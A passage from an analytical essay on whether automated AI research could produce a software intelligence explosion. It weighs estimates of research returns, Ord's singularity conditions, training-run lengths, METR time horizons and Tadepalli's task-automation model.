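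Even though it is slowing, the loop still produces a thousandfold improvement in about eight years. A human workforce of constant size, starting at the same pace and facing the same β, would need about 132 years for the same ten doublings, because nothing would offset the growing difficulty. An r below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but the loop can still make progress much faster than it would otherwise be.

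The ratio r = λ/β also does not determine how quickly growth speeds up or slows down. The change in doubling time from one doubling to the next depends on the difference λ − β. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.75, r is again 1.2, but the model blows up after about 10 first-doubling times instead of 15. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is still 1.2, but the model blows up after about 29.

Human population growth is a real example of a loop with r above 1, though over a much longer time. In Forethought's rough figures, the world's population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. A larger population had more farmers and more people inventing better ways to farm, so food supply could more than double when the population doubled. The acceleration ended in the later twentieth century, as people grew richer and had smaller families. Food production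 kept improving, but people no longer used the extra output to raise more children. An AI company could similarly end an acceleration by using its better AI for something other than research.

### How researchers estimate r

The quick way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. This works if both grow at steady percentage rates, because L^λ/A^β must then stay constant. That means λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. A field whose efficiency doubles every year while its workforce doubles every two years has an r of 2.

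This shortcut can go badly wrong when growth has not been steady. If a team of constant size keeps improving its program for years, its input growth is zero, and dividing by that would make r infinite. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a milder case in computer chess, the field with their best data. They measured the progress of Stockfish, a free chess program, at 255 points in time, and counted an improvement of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests that the program's developers ran each day.

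Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so the quick method gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's full equation to the two series, allowing for noise and sudden jumps, and got λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which makes r about 0.83. If Stockfish's developers had been programs whose number rose with its efficiency, an r of 2.4 would have implied an explosion, while 0.83 would have implied a slowdown, with each doubling of efficiency taking 6% longer than the last. The standard error on the lower estimate is 0.15, so r could still be slightly above 1.

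For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress per field. They started from a very broad guess about λ and β and updated it using that rate. In computer vision, where programs recognise what is in an image, efficiency doubled every 9 months from 2012 to 2022. They measured research input by the number of people publishing on the subject and estimated r at 1.44.

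Later estimates for AI build on similar data. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2. They started from the vision figure, raised it because better software also lets AI do new things, and lowered it because laboratories have limited compute for experiments. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill got 1.26 for vision and 1.89 for language models, figures that Tadepalli reproduces.

Tadepalli's own estimate is the newest. Most earlier estimates measured the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on the compute needed for inference. Tadepalli therefore gave most weight to how quickly inference compute had fallen for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and combined this with three measures of training efficiency. On the combined measure, efficiency doubled every 9.0 months, while the staff of leading laboratories doubled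 every 9.7 months, so r was 1.07. The inference measure alone would have given about 1.36.

| Field | Estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
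| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Logic-problem solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI, mainly inference | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only two of the ranges exclude values below 1. The nine rows are also far from independent, since the vision estimates share some of their data. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 work made r central to the debate over a software intelligence explosion, put the raw returns between 1 and 4. After allowing for limited experiment compute, they considered 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range. Forethought concluded that the software loop has roughly even odds of accelerating by itself, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles. In Tadepalli's simulations, which drew each input from its plausible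 range, this r exceeded 1 in 56% of runs. The evidence therefore places r near 1 but does not show whether it is above or below.

Estimates for the economy as a whole are much lower. US productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research input by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. More complete methods give 0.25 to 0.32. At that rate, productivity doubles once for every three or four doublings of research. A software intelligence explosion would require AI research to be several times more responsive to effort than research in general. The software estimates suggest that it is, but they come from fields that were new or growing fast, where easy discoveries may have been unusually common.

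### What counts as research input?

The largest source of disagreement is often the choice of what to count as research input. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where the input could be the people working on the best programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. A narrow count usually grows faster in a young field because it starts from a lower base. If efficiency doubles every year, counting a narrow group that also doubles every year gives an r of 1, while counting a broad group that doubles every three years gives an r of 3.

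Spending is no easier to use as a measure. When a field already spends heavily, part of a doubled budget may go to higher wages, and the new researchers may be less productive than the existing ones. Patent counts can change because the law has changed. Fields also borrow from each other. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who produced the best-known estimates of how much harder ideas are getting to find, wanted to include the falling price of light. They gave up because they could not construct a single series for the research behind it, which ranged from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

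Returns to research effort are especially hard to estimate in AI because laboratories expanded their computing power and their staff at the same time. If the experiments made possible by the extra compute caused much of the progress, an estimate that counts only staff overstates their contribution. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, finds that counting compute as a second input cuts the effective returns to about a third, which puts them below 1. The same data can therefore support the conclusion that self-improvement speeds up or that it dies away, depending on how well extra AI labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

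Efficiency, the output side, is uncertain too. A new training method may save far more compute on a large model than on a small one, or improve results on one test but not another, so no single number describes the gain. Tadepalli gives a plausible range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year for AI's efficiency growth. With staff growth held at its central value, r varies from about 0.5 to 2.3 across that range.

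More data of the same kind would not necessarily help separate λ from β, because many combinations of the two fit equally well when input and output both grow smoothly. In the US productivity figures, the two series move together so closely that 67 years of data provide about as much information for telling λ and β apart as 3 independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not even reject the hypothesis that research input had no effect on productivity. They could reject the equivalent hypothesis for chess, but they warn that developers may have run more tests when they saw promising ideas, in which case the progress partly caused the effort.

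Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments instead, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. This would separate the effect of compute from that of labour, which historical data can't do. The estimates would still have to be extrapolated a long way, because they come from laboratories with hundreds or thousands of human researchers, and an explosion would involve vastly more AI labour working at once. Duplication could become much worse at that scale, which would lower λ, or it could become milder, since copies of one AI may coordinate better than people do.

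### Rising recalcitrance

Bostrom posed the question in more general terms in *Superintelligence*, before most of these estimates existed. He described the growth of a system's intelligence, I, as a ratio:

dI/dt = O/R

O is "optimization power", the effort put into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. A smarter system can contribute more to its own improvement, so O rises with intelligence, I. If R is constant and O is proportional to I, growth is exponential. People often call this an explosion, although the doubling time stays constant.

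Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objected that recalcitrance may also rise with intelligence. A system would probably make the easiest improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. If effort and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, they cancel out. A system ten times as intelligent puts in ten times the effort against ten times the recalcitrance, so it gains the same number of points each year as before, and growth is linear. Benthall did not consider this objection decisive, since he had no measurement of recalcitrance, but it shows that a system can improve itself without its growth speeding up.

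Jones's model puts both positions on one scale. If the AI's effort rises in proportion to its ability, λ is 1, constant recalcitrance corresponds to β = 1 and r = 1, and Benthall's straight line corresponds to β = 2 and r = 0.5. His objection therefore depends on how far r falls below 1. He has to show that improvements get harder faster than the growing AI workforce can compensate. The model already assumes that they get harder, and the chess data confirm it.

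The central estimates for software suggest that improvements do not get harder to find as quickly as in Benthall's example, since even the estimate for chess, 0.83, is well above 0.5. But several of the ranges extend to 0.5 or below, and the figure for the US economy is lower still. These estimates also measure efficiency, not the intelligence that Bostrom and Benthall had in mind. An AI could become steadily cheaper to run while the next advance in its thinking became much harder to find.

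Benthall's second argument was about the limits of prediction, which he considered a necessary part of intelligence. A system can calculate more accurately only until its calculations are perfect, and faster only until it reaches the limit of its hardware. Beyond that it needs better data, which it has to get from the outside world. Past values of r can't refute this argument, because they measure how research responded to effort far from any such limit, not how far away the limit is.

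Forethought also expects r to fall below 1 eventually, making any acceleration part of an S-shaped curve. A small fall could be enough to end the acceleration. In the first worked case, where the model blows up in seven and a half years, acceleration would stop if β rose from 0.5 to 0.6. That difference is not much bigger than the standard error on β in the chess data, which provide the most precise estimate of β for any of these software fields.

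## How fast could the acceleration become?

In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^q, any q above 1 makes A reach infinity by a definite date. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends heavily on the formula. Growth can stay faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity. If self-improving AI does speed up, Ord expects this kind of growth by default, because building each successor takes time.

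### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord replaces the power of A with an arbitrary function, so that dA/dt = f(A). His main example is

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A. Each doubling of A raises that rate by the same amount, whereas in the power-law model each doubling multiplies it by the same factor. Suppose A takes a year to go from 2 to 4. A then squares every year, reaching 16 after two years, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and about 4.3 billion after five. This is called double exponential growth. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but A remains finite at every date.

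To see when growth does reach infinity, add up the time it takes. At speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from a starting level A₀ takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this integral converges and f stays above zero throughout. Convergence means that the times taken by infinitely many successive gains add up to a finite total. If f(A) = A², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … adds up to 1. If f(A) = A log A, the time for the nth doubling shrinks only about as fast as 1/n, and 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit.

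The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same borderline in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), where computers produced knowledge at a rate set by their total power. If power rose in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential. If power rose with the square of knowledge, for example because knowledge made computers both faster and more numerous, growth reached a singularity. He was surprised that such a modest assumption was enough. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he tried exponents just above 1 and still got a singularity, 10 units of time away with an exponent of 1.1 and 100 units away with 1.01. The singularity disappeared when he made power proportional to knowledge times its logarithm, and returned when he squared the logarithm.

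Real research could follow A log A if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Ord concedes that this would require a narrow set of conditions, and that growth would not follow A log A if discoveries got harder to find.

No finite set of measurements can show whether an AI's ability is heading for a singularity, where it would become infinite by a finite date, because that depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has reached. Suppose measured ability rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by 10 points a month, ability stays finite on every date, even though the first three months look like the approach to a singularity.

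### Why steps matter

In all these equations, each improvement starts helping with research immediately, but a real successor contributes nothing until it is built. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up again, so the volume rises in steps, which last about a tenth of a second if the two are 30 metres apart. Steps that short can be left out of a model, but for AI the time for one turn of the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, may be months or years.

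Suppose each generation takes 3 months, and each new system's ability equals its predecessor's ability plus the square of that ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then reaches about 3.3 million after 15 months. The continuous equation with the same numbers reaches infinity after 3 months, when the stepwise version has only doubled.

If each generation of the loop takes a fixed time, capability remains finite at every date, however large the gains per generation. Only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if the generation time varies but never falls below some minimum above zero.

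Ord's Singularity Theorem states exactly what a singularity requires. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth turn takes and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Ability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if,

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

Doing well on one condition does not make up for failing the other. The machines that gain 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 fail the second, no matter how quickly each machine follows the last.

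The absence of a singularity is no evidence that an intelligence explosion would be mild, as two of Ord's cases show. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n of a day and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits, all in just over two days. This growth isn't singular, because infinitely many turns would take infinitely long. In the second case, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 of a day and adds only 1/n to A. Infinitely many turns would take only about 101 days, so this growth is singular, but A rises by only about 14 in the first million turns, which take nearly two weeks.

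A measure of AI capability can reach infinity without the AI becoming infinitely intelligent. For example, an AI that fails one task in 100 completes about 100 tasks per failure, and that figure becomes infinite if the AI merely reaches 100% success on that kind of task. Ord points out that time horizons behave in much the same way, so he considers them a poor tool for detecting an explosion.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

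A model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, shows how generation times could add up to a finite total. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 1 year, the third 6 months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

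The tenth doubling takes about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. After four years, the model has gone through infinitely many doublings.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that a steady budget bought a growing number of artificial computer scientists. If a year's budget could buy the capacity of the whole human computer science community at the starting price, growth in the model became infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it took 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.5, less than five times as long as with the full budget. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, and for the 11-year case he predicted growth by a factor of at least 100.

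Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time if generation times fall quickly enough, even if they don't halve each time. If the nth generation of machines were n times as fast as the first, the doublings would take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. A million of them would take about 29 years, and the total would keep growing without limit as more were added. If the nth generation were n² times as fast, the doublings would take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into about 3.3 years.

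If no generation can take less than 3 months, Solomonoff's doublings take 24 months, then 12, then 6, and then 3 months each.

| Time since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a 3-month minimum | Speed if every doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 | 8 |
| 8 years | – | 2.1 million | 16 |

The growth rate stops rising after three and a half years. From then on, speed grows exponentially, doubling every 3 months, or rising 16-fold a year. This assumes that each turn multiplies speed by the same factor. If each turn added the same amount instead, growth would become linear. If the factor kept rising, growth would stay faster than exponential, though speed still could not reach infinity in a finite time.

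### How short could a generation become?

The loops in AI development run at very different speeds. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improvements to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, take months to produce results. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips, may take decades. Ord expects AI to shorten all of these times substantially, but only down to some minimum for each. The quickest loops change the least. An AI that keeps rewriting its scaffold while its weights stay the same will probably soon run out of improvements, so the overall pace depends on the slower loops.

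Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) put the length of a leading training run at about 3 months and the gap between leading models at one to two years. According to Epoch AI, training runs had been getting longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year, whereas a software intelligence explosion requires them to get shorter.

Training runs can be too long to be worthwhile, because a run that starts today must use today's chips and methods. A laboratory with a fixed finishing date can start early and train for longer, or wait and train with better chips and methods. If the effective compute that a day of training provides grows at a continuous rate g, the best length is 1/g. Epoch AI's figures are a 3-fold improvement in methods and a 1.35-fold improvement in chips per dollar each year, which makes g about 1.4 per year and the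 longest worthwhile run 8.6 months. Its central estimate was that actual runs would reach this limit around May 2027. If methods improved ten times as fast, the limit would fall to about one month, so an explosion would push laboratories towards shorter runs.

Laboratories could shorten training runs by using some of their efficiency gains to save time. When a method halves the compute that a model needs, a laboratory can train an equally good model in half the time, provided it can do enough of the work in parallel. In Forethought's central case without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which goes entirely into halving the training time, so the acceleration is only about 20% slower. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two,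 a much larger proportional delay.

The delay is longer if research becomes fully automated suddenly, while training runs are still long. Forethought also modelled this case, starting with software efficiency doubling roughly every month. The table shows how many months pass before efficiency becomes infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
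|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought tentatively concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under 10 months unless training runs have already become shorter. The main exception is improvement that needs no new pretraining, such as better prompting, better tools, more efficient inference and perhaps fine-tuning. These models set no minimum on training time, so they still end at infinity. Adding Ord's minimum would make growth exponential in the last part of each model run.

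Experiments also take time. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a small fraction of companies' research and development compute. For the Chinese company MiniMax, the central estimate was about 12%, excluding its Hailuo models. Speeding up final runs would therefore leave most of the research process unchanged. Small experiments may become very short, but testing whether a method still works at full scale probably requires a nearly full-scale run.

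Chip production is even slower. Solomonoff's twentieth doubling would require a new generation of computers two minutes after the last, so the time needed to make chips would stop the doublings from getting faster long before then.

### How many years of progress could fit into one?

A software intelligence explosion could be enormous without reaching a singularity. In 2025, Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate its size. Their simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. It then holds the company's compute constant. The result depends on the initial speed-up from the new labour, the returns to research (r), and the distance to the limits of efficiency.

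They measured the outcome in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting each tenfold gain in efficiency as one year. They gave about a 60% chance that the explosion would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Recent progress came about equally from more compute and better software, whereas in the simulation it all comes from software.

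They assume efficiency can rise by between 6 and 16 factors of ten from the starting point before it reaches its limit. Of these, 4 to 10 lie beyond the human brain's learning efficiency. They estimated the second range by listing ways a machine could learn better than a person, such as using more relevant data, training for longer than a human lifetime and sharing what it learns with other systems, and then multiplying together a guess for the gain from each. The highest guesses came to 14 factors of ten, which they cut to 10 because the total seemed extreme and some gains might overlap.

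Davidson and his co-author thought ten years of progress in one year was unlikely, partly because it would require a ten-billion-fold improvement, and r would probably fall below 1 along the way. Recorded gains are also far smaller. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about a hundredfold in three years, and they knew of no well-supported case that was much larger. But that figure measures the compute needed to reproduce an old model, and there may be more room to improve what a fixed amount of compute can achieve. Davidson accepted that this weakened the argument. Other technologies have also improved more, such as transistors, whose cost fell roughly a hundred-million-fold between 1969 and 2005.

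When Davidson raised the upper limit by another six orders of magnitude, the chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of fifteen years of progress in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. The more dramatic forecasts therefore depend heavily on this limit, which nobody has measured.

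Critics objected that the simulation made guesses look like findings. For example, the estimate for better data ranged from 3-fold to 300-fold, and one critic asked what ruled out 3 million. Davidson agreed that the limits were especially speculative and that the range could reasonably be much wider. He argued that explicit guesses let other people substitute their own and see what changes. That is a good reason to build the model, but it does not make the 20% figure more reliable.

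The three quantities also leave out generation time, and a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. If each successor takes three months, four generations fit in a year. To make three years of progress in that year, each generation would have to be about 5.6 times as efficient as the last, and to make ten years of progress, about 316 times. With one-month generations, the figures fall to 1.8 and 6.8. Three years of progress in one therefore looks compatible with present training times, while ten would need much shorter runs, huge gains per run, or large improvements that don't require retraining.

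Data is another weak point, as Davidson acknowledged. The simulation counts data as part of software, although much past progress came from training on a one-time stock of human writing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that beyond human level, AI would have to generate better data than any that now exists. It predicts that this would slow an explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data.

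The simulation also treats making researchers smarter as equivalent to adding more copies of them. A few months into an intelligence explosion, the best AI might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would reach, and there is almost no evidence on how much this would speed up research. Davidson's central assumptions imply that AI researchers trained with ten times the effective compute advance the field 4 times as fast. When he checked this against a survey of laboratory staff and another researcher's estimate, he got a speedup of only 2.2 times, so the model may overstate the benefit of greater intelligence within the human range. Neither figure comes from observing researchers more capable than humans.

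## Must the AI take on harder research, or is cheaper AI enough?

Under the basic model's formula for research labour, L = CA, enough weak researchers can replace a great one. Tadepalli illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The basic model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. That is hard to believe, because a thousand people who cannot tell which experiment is worth running will not be able to tell as a group either, and the same is true of a thousand copies of a weak AI.

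### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, divides research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and people must do the rest. The number of human researchers, L, and the compute that runs the AI workers are both fixed. The AI workers' total labour, X, measured in human-researcher equivalents, is the compute multiplied by their efficiency. Better capability raises α, and better efficiency raises X.

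The result depends on how well plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0 there is no making up, and the worst-supplied task sets the pace of everything. Anywhere below 1, the scarcer input holds back the rest. Nobody has measured σ for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation. If the laboratory allocates its people and compute as well as possible, research output is

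R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, a value that some other models of AI-driven growth use, this simplifies to

R = 1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

Once α exceeds X/(L + X), AI labour is spread so thinly that some people produce more by returning to tasks AI can already do, and output is just L + X. The table applies these formulas to a laboratory with 100 human researchers, whose output without AI would be 100.

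| Share of tasks AI can do | 100 AI workers | 1,000 AI workers | 10,000 AI workers | Unlimited AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 364 | 396 | 400 |
| 90% | 200 | 1,099 | 5,525 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 200 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 1,000,000 |

If AI can do half the tasks, multiplying AI labour by a hundred less than doubles output, because the 100 people still have to do the other half. With only 100 AI workers, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 99% does not increase output, because the same workers are spread over more tasks.

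### Two conditions

In the growth-model version, A stands for the general level of AI technology instead of efficiency alone. As A rises, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ), and AI labour grows as A^η. The exponents μ (mu) and η (eta) measure how strongly each responds to better technology. Progress follows Jones's equation with R as the labour, so the percentage growth rate of A is δR^λ/A^β. Growth keeps speeding up only if R^λ grows faster than A^β.

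Research output has two ceilings. It can't exceed the total supply of labour, L + X, which for large X grows like A^η. The growth rate can therefore rise no faster than A^(λη−β), and it keeps rising only if

λη > β

Output also can't exceed what the human tasks allow. With unlimited AI labour, it would be L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)). When the human share halves, people can concentrate on what is left, and this ceiling rises fourfold at σ = 0.5 or about sixfold at σ = 0.61. Since 1 − α shrinks as A^(−μ), the ceiling grows like A^(μ/(1−σ)), and growth keeps speeding up only if

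λμ > (1 − σ)β

In the long run, output follows whichever ceiling rises more slowly, so meeting both conditions is necessary and sufficient for a software intelligence explosion. Dividing the left side of each condition by its right side gives an efficiency return, λη/β, and a capability return, λμ/((1 − σ)β), both of which must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the r of the earlier estimates, applied to the cost of running AI.

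If only the efficiency return exceeds 1, AI keeps getting cheaper, but the tasks left to humans make up a growing share of the real cost of research, which economists call a Baumol effect. If only the capability return exceeds 1, AI can do nearly any task, but the AI workforce barely grows, so there are too few workers to keep up as ideas get harder to find.

People never drop out of research completely in this model, since A^(−μ) never reaches zero. An explosion needs the human share to shrink fast enough, not to disappear. This makes the condition easier to test, because researchers can measure how fast automation is advancing now without waiting for it to finish.

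The objection about weak researchers still partly applies. Within any single task in the model, an AI that does the work brilliantly is equivalent to one that does it adequately at a lower price. This assumption is more plausible for writing a data loader than for deciding what to study next.

### Measuring how hard a task AI can do

No one has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli uses the time horizon instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. AI models then attempt the same tasks. In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry of METR (2026) gives the curve that turns the results into a horizon. It is equivalent to

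p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls off. At t = h the chance is 50%. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. The AI usually works several times faster than a person would. The horizon also isn't a sharp boundary between tasks the AI can and can't do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

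In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised set of tasks, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the trend got steeper.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is a weak test of the revision because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, much of the change comes from which tasks METR counted. The new tasks lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, making the line between them steeper.

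METR updated the measure again in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### Trouble at the long end

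Horizon estimates are least reliable for long tasks, which matter most for this question. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that would take a person 8 hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest, and no task was longer than 30 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR later marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks.

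Barry found that the 12-hour figure was sensitive to choices that seem harmless. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public cut it to about 7 hours. More surprisingly, when Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Errors in the task lengths probably inflate the longest horizons too. Barry's rough correction lowers them by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible.

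METR's tasks were also cleaner than most work, with clear goals and automatic scoring. METR's *Notes* report a separate test in which the maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic checks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's work, where the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. The horizon has still grown by several orders of magnitude, but these results make it a doubtful measure of how much real research AI can take over.

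### From horizons to a share of research

In the conversion, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The share of research left to people is then the share of working hours spent on longer tasks. Tadepalli also assumes that this share follows a Pareto distribution, in which the hours in tasks longer than T fall in proportion to T^(−k), where the tail index k measures how quickly long tasks become rare.

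With Tadepalli's central estimate of k, 1.31, doubling the horizon multiplies the human share by 2^(−1.31), or about 0.4, so each doubling removes about 60% of the remaining human work. If people now do half the work, they would do about 20% after one more doubling, 8% after two and 3% after three.

The rest is arithmetic on yearly growth rates, measured in natural logarithms:

1. A doubling every 131 days is a growth rate of 1.93.
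2. About 46% of that came from better software and the rest from more compute. With compute fixed, the rate falls to 0.88, which means a doubling only every nine months or so.
3. Multiplying by k gives 1.16, the rate at which the human share shrinks.
4. Dividing by 1 − σ, or 0.39, gives about 2.97, the growth rate of the human ceiling on research.
5. Research staff grew at a rate of 0.86, and 2.97 divided by 0.86 gives a capability return of 3.45.

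Each doubling of cumulative research raises the human ceiling about 11-fold, though a twofold rise would have been enough. The newer doubling time of 3.6 months would put the return above 4.

The weakest input is probably k. Tadepalli estimated it only from METR tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, and just 15 of those took longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, less than half the current horizon. The tasks also aren't a sample of research work. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) explains that METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two. Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because as an AI fails less often, its failures tend to be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

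Still, the capability return could be somewhat lower than estimated and remain above 1. If k is 0.52, the low end of Tadepalli's range, doubling the horizon removes only 30% of the remaining human work, and the return is about 1.4. The return is also about 1.4 if k stays at 1.31 but tasks can't substitute for each other at all. It drops well below 1, to roughly 0.5, only if k is 0.52 and tasks can't substitute for each other.

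### What the 49% means

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each time drawing the six uncertain inputs from ranges of values. The capability return had a central estimate of 3.45 and a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency return, as given earlier, had a central estimate of 1.07 and a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
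| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The median capability return across the simulations was only 2.01, because the central values of k and σ are towards the favourable end of their ranges. Even so, efficiency had the lower return in 80% of runs. On this evidence, AI is taking on harder research fast enough but may not be getting cheaper fast enough.

The 49% is the share of simulations that produced an explosion, and Tadepalli cautions against reading it as the probability of one. The simulations draw their inputs from ranges that one researcher chose to cover the published estimates, which are noisy and describe the past. For example, one of the four sources behind the efficiency figure counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, and it puts the gain between 2012 and 2023 at just 2.6-fold. Leaving that source out would raise the central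 efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26, and the 49% would rise too. Essentially none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%.

The percentage also depends on the model being right. The model counts only the compute used to run AI workers, but research also needs compute for experiments, and including that would make an explosion harder. On the other hand, the model may underestimate what very capable AI researchers would add, because it treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at a task people can already do. The model also assumes that some human work always remains, so it can't describe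 what happens after full automation.

### Should horizons grow faster than exponentially?

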